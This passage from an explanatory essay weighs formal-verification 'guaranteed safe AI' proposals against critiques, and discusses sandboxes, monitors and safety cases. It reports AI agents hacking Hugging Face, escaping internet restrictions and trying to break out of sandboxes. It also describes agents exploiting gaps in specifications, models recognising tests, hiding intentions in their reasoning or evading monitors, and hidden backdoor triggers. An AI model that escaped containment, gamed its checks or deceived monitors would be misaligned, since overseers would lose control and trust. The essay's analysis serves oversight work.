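They also see advantages in writing the assumptions down. Regulators and the public could read a specification and object to it. Countries that distrust each other could check the same proof, much as inspections let them check compliance with nuclear treaties. The first specifications and verification tools would be expensive, but developers could reuse them for later systems, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests for each new model.

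The hardest component to build is the world model, especially when it has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest a model that allows a person to act in any of a wide range of ways and a verifier that checks that a rule holds for all of them. This works well for a rule such as "never place an order without the officer's signature", which the agent can obey whatever the officer does.

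This approach works badly for a rule against manipulating the officer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, describes it as suited to systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could produce a sound approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. If the model allows the officer to react to a message in any way, then any message could mislead him, and the verifier would have to block them all. If it allows only some reactions, somebody has to show that real officers never react differently.

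### The dispute over world models

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that, under the proposal, developers who cannot show that an AI system is safe would instead have to show that their world model matches the world, which may be just as hard. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the program would not fail from certain bugs in its code, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites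 an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By these figures, using verification to remove all of the software risk would have saved about one mission in ten, which can make it worthwhile, but about 40% of missions would still have failed.

Dickson thinks the modelling is hopeless in the near term for biology and misinformation. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a body for years. For misinformation, it is unclear whose minds the model should include, because anyone might read a chatbot's answer after somebody posts it.

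One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim about DNA than the paper makes. But the paper contains both the weaker and the stronger claim. One passage suggests machines that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens, which a program could enforce by checking each order against a list. Another describes an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is sound against the stronger claim but has little force against the list, though a list would miss a pathogen nobody had thought to include.

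Dickson also wrote that supporters of the approach expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answered that the paper allows probabilistic specifications, so a guarantee could be a limit on the chance of harm. This corrects Dickson's description, but the modelling problem remains. To prove that a sequence has less than a one in a million chance of harming people, engineers still need a model of how sequences harm people.

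Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that the most worrying AI systems are those able to carry out complicated plans reliably. If such a system can predict the world that well, they argue, an accurate enough model must be possible. But people may not be able to read or audit whatever the system uses to make its predictions, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that accuracy may trade off against interpretability when a model includes people. Less reliable systems can also do serious damage, even if their plans usually fail.

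They also answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model only makes explicit. If no accurate enough world model is possible, no method can ensure that the system obeys the specification. That is probably right, but it does not show that such a model is possible. A critic could accept the argument and conclude that developers should not give such a system that much freedom.

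Much of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "guarantee". If a guarantee is a statement that follows from stated assumptions, the Perseverance engineers had one, and so do engineers who verify an aircraft's controller against a model of its flight. Dickson uses the word to mean a promise about what will happen in the world, and he is right that nobody has a guarantee in that sense. The practical question is how often the assumptions will fail. Engineers have long records of how aircraft fly to help them answer this for a controller, but they have nothing comparable for an agent on the internet.

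Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called plans for monitoring pointless if developers really had a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to keep checking that model. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring to look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hand control to a simpler backup system if it finds any. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before extending its use, which leaves less time for the assumptions to go wrong.

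### Guarantees for code and for containment

The verifier does not always need a model of the outside world. If the maintenance agent writes a program to sort delivery records by date, engineers can require that the output be in date order and contain exactly the same records as the input. A computer can then try to prove that the program meets both requirements for every possible list. The proof does not involve the agent's billions of parameters, so Hatfield-Dodds's point about size does not apply.

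The specification still has to be complete. If engineers forget to require that the output contain the same records as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list is never out of order. METR's experience suggests that a capable agent may look for this kind of gap.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer similar examples, such as translating old code into a safer programming language and proving that the two versions behave alike. They also propose machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. They acknowledge that such proofs can fail at the hardware level, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the chips' physical properties.

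Critics mostly accept work of this kind. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace research on the safety of general systems. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, and he says that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next best action and carrying out the answer. A proof that the officer's program is correct would not stop such an agent from emailing the wrong supplier.

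Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach can work even if the AI system remains uninterpretable, which seems to conflict with DARPA's objection to "tacking on" reasoning tools in CLARA. The two positions are compatible if what matters is what the checker can observe. A checker for a sorting program can observe everything relevant to the specification, unlike the checker in the ANSR driving study.

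Narrow guarantees for agents are most useful for containment. Engineers run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. The rule "no connection to any outside address" is precise and applies whatever the agent is trying to do. AI Forge's June 2026 challenges include one to build sandboxes that are "provably secure-by-construction" and designed on the assumption that the agent cannot be trusted. DARPA recognises that checking every action before it happens would be too slow, and suggests doing so only for high-stakes actions and auditing a sample of the rest.

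Recent events show both the need for this work and its difficulty. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of its own system.

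Cutting the internet connection makes a guarantee much easier to obtain, because the agent can then reach only machines that engineers control. But the maintenance agent is no longer useful without that connection. Developers can accept this during training, but an agent that has to read suppliers' websites needs some access, and the proof must cover every permitted connection. For example, even an agent that could only search could leak stock figures through its search terms.

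### Proofs of what nobody can guarantee

When DARPA announced AIQ, it said the program was meant to establish a model's limits as well as its abilities. A few proofs that some guarantees are impossible already exist outside the program.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that a system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that the three are incompatible.

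A trick from Alan Turing's work on computability shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a program queries the AI system about whether the program itself will run forever, stops if the answer is "yes", and otherwise keeps running. Either "yes" or "no" would then be false, so a system that never makes false claims must decline to answer, and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program will run forever, but the system cannot say so.

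In practice, the result means that a supplier could not keep a promise of both perfect truthfulness and complete superiority to people. It depends on the words "never" and "always", so it does not rule out a system that makes one false claim in a million, or one that does better than people at nearly everything.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most doubt that one exists. But this limit applies to the worst cases. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete scheduling problems because the ones they meet are easier than the worst, and they can design software so that proofs about it are easy to find.

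The hidden triggers that Dalrymple and colleagues mention matter more to the armed forces. If an opponent can plant a trigger that ordinary prompts almost never reveal, methods that rely on the answers to such prompts, as AIQ's are meant to, cannot guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier has no trigger. The military would then have to control where the model comes from or limit the harm it could do. A theorem that settled whether such triggers can be planted in the kinds of models the armed forces buy could save more money than a slightly better prediction of benchmark scores.

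### Assurance cases

An assurance case, which developers of frontier models usually call a safety case, can use evidence that falls short of a guarantee. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

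Some safety cases rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, cites a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Such an argument can be simple and convincing while a model is weak, but it stops working once the model acquires the ability. Developers then have to argue that the model won't use the ability or that their safeguards will stop it.

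On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Aircraft makers can draw on decades of data about how engines and wings fail, and they don't have to account for an engine recognising a test and behaving differently, as an AI model might.

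The technical part of the documentation covers how the company trains a model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold would help quantify the correction for recognised tests. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there.

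Testing layers of protection separately can support a much stronger claim than testing the whole system. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in one run out of 100, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, harm gets through once in a million runs. About 300 failure-free trials of each layer would support its figure with 95% confidence, compared with three million trials of the whole system. Confidence in all three figures together would be lower, at about 86%.

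Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation as a standard method of safety engineering, but it holds only if the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. A model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to evade the monitor. If the monitor missed half of such escapes, harm would get through once in 20,000 runs, 50 times as often as the calculation predicts. The safety case would then have to include evidence from escapes by the strongest available models. OpenAI has its own models attack its sandboxes, which could provide that evidence.

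Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's management rules for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the training team's argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The dissenting report is a good safeguard against the training team being persuaded by its own argument, but the report's writer and the reviewers all work for a company that benefits when training continues.

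OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to complement the cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will test four claims:

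- that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions
- that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour
- that models have not attempted it during internal use
- that their reasoning would reveal it if they did

These claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers of Apollo's reports may therefore have to trust some conclusions without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give assessors the same access as employees. A formal proof would avoid this weakness because anyone could check it by computer, but nobody knows how to write one for any of the four claims.

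### Whether the research is worth funding

For people who think advanced AI poses little risk of catastrophe, the value of this research is ordinary reliability. DARPA's programs cost little compared with military purchases. If a $50 million program had one chance in ten of stopping the armed forces from buying a $1 billion system that would fail in the field, the expected saving would be $100 million. Verified software and better sandboxes would be useful even sooner, because companies and agencies need protection from hackers whatever happens with AI.

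For those who think the risk is high, almost any real reduction would justify the spending. It is harder to judge whether the money and researchers could do more good elsewhere. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a theory that takes ten years will come too late, and monitoring and containment should come first. Dickson expects that even artificial general intelligence will not improve formal models enough in time. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems limited to proving theorems can do much of the expert work of verification before more dangerous systems exist.

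Since their paper, AI systems have become much better at formal mathematics, and AIQ's researchers use them to translate theories into a form that a computer can check. But no comparable advance has appeared in describing harm precisely or in modelling people and the internet, and those are the weak points for open-ended agents. New funding would therefore probably do more good on those problems, or in proving which guarantees are impossible, than on faster proof tools, which mathematicians and AI companies already have reasons to build.

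High risk also makes a misleading guarantee more harmful. If a commander reads "proved safe" without the assumptions, he may give an agent access that he would have refused after seeing ordinary test results. Dalrymple and colleagues and Hatfield-Dodds both favour a portfolio of methods, which gives some protection against this mistake. A program that funds proofs can add to that protection at low cost by also funding a separate team to look for situations where the assumptions fail.
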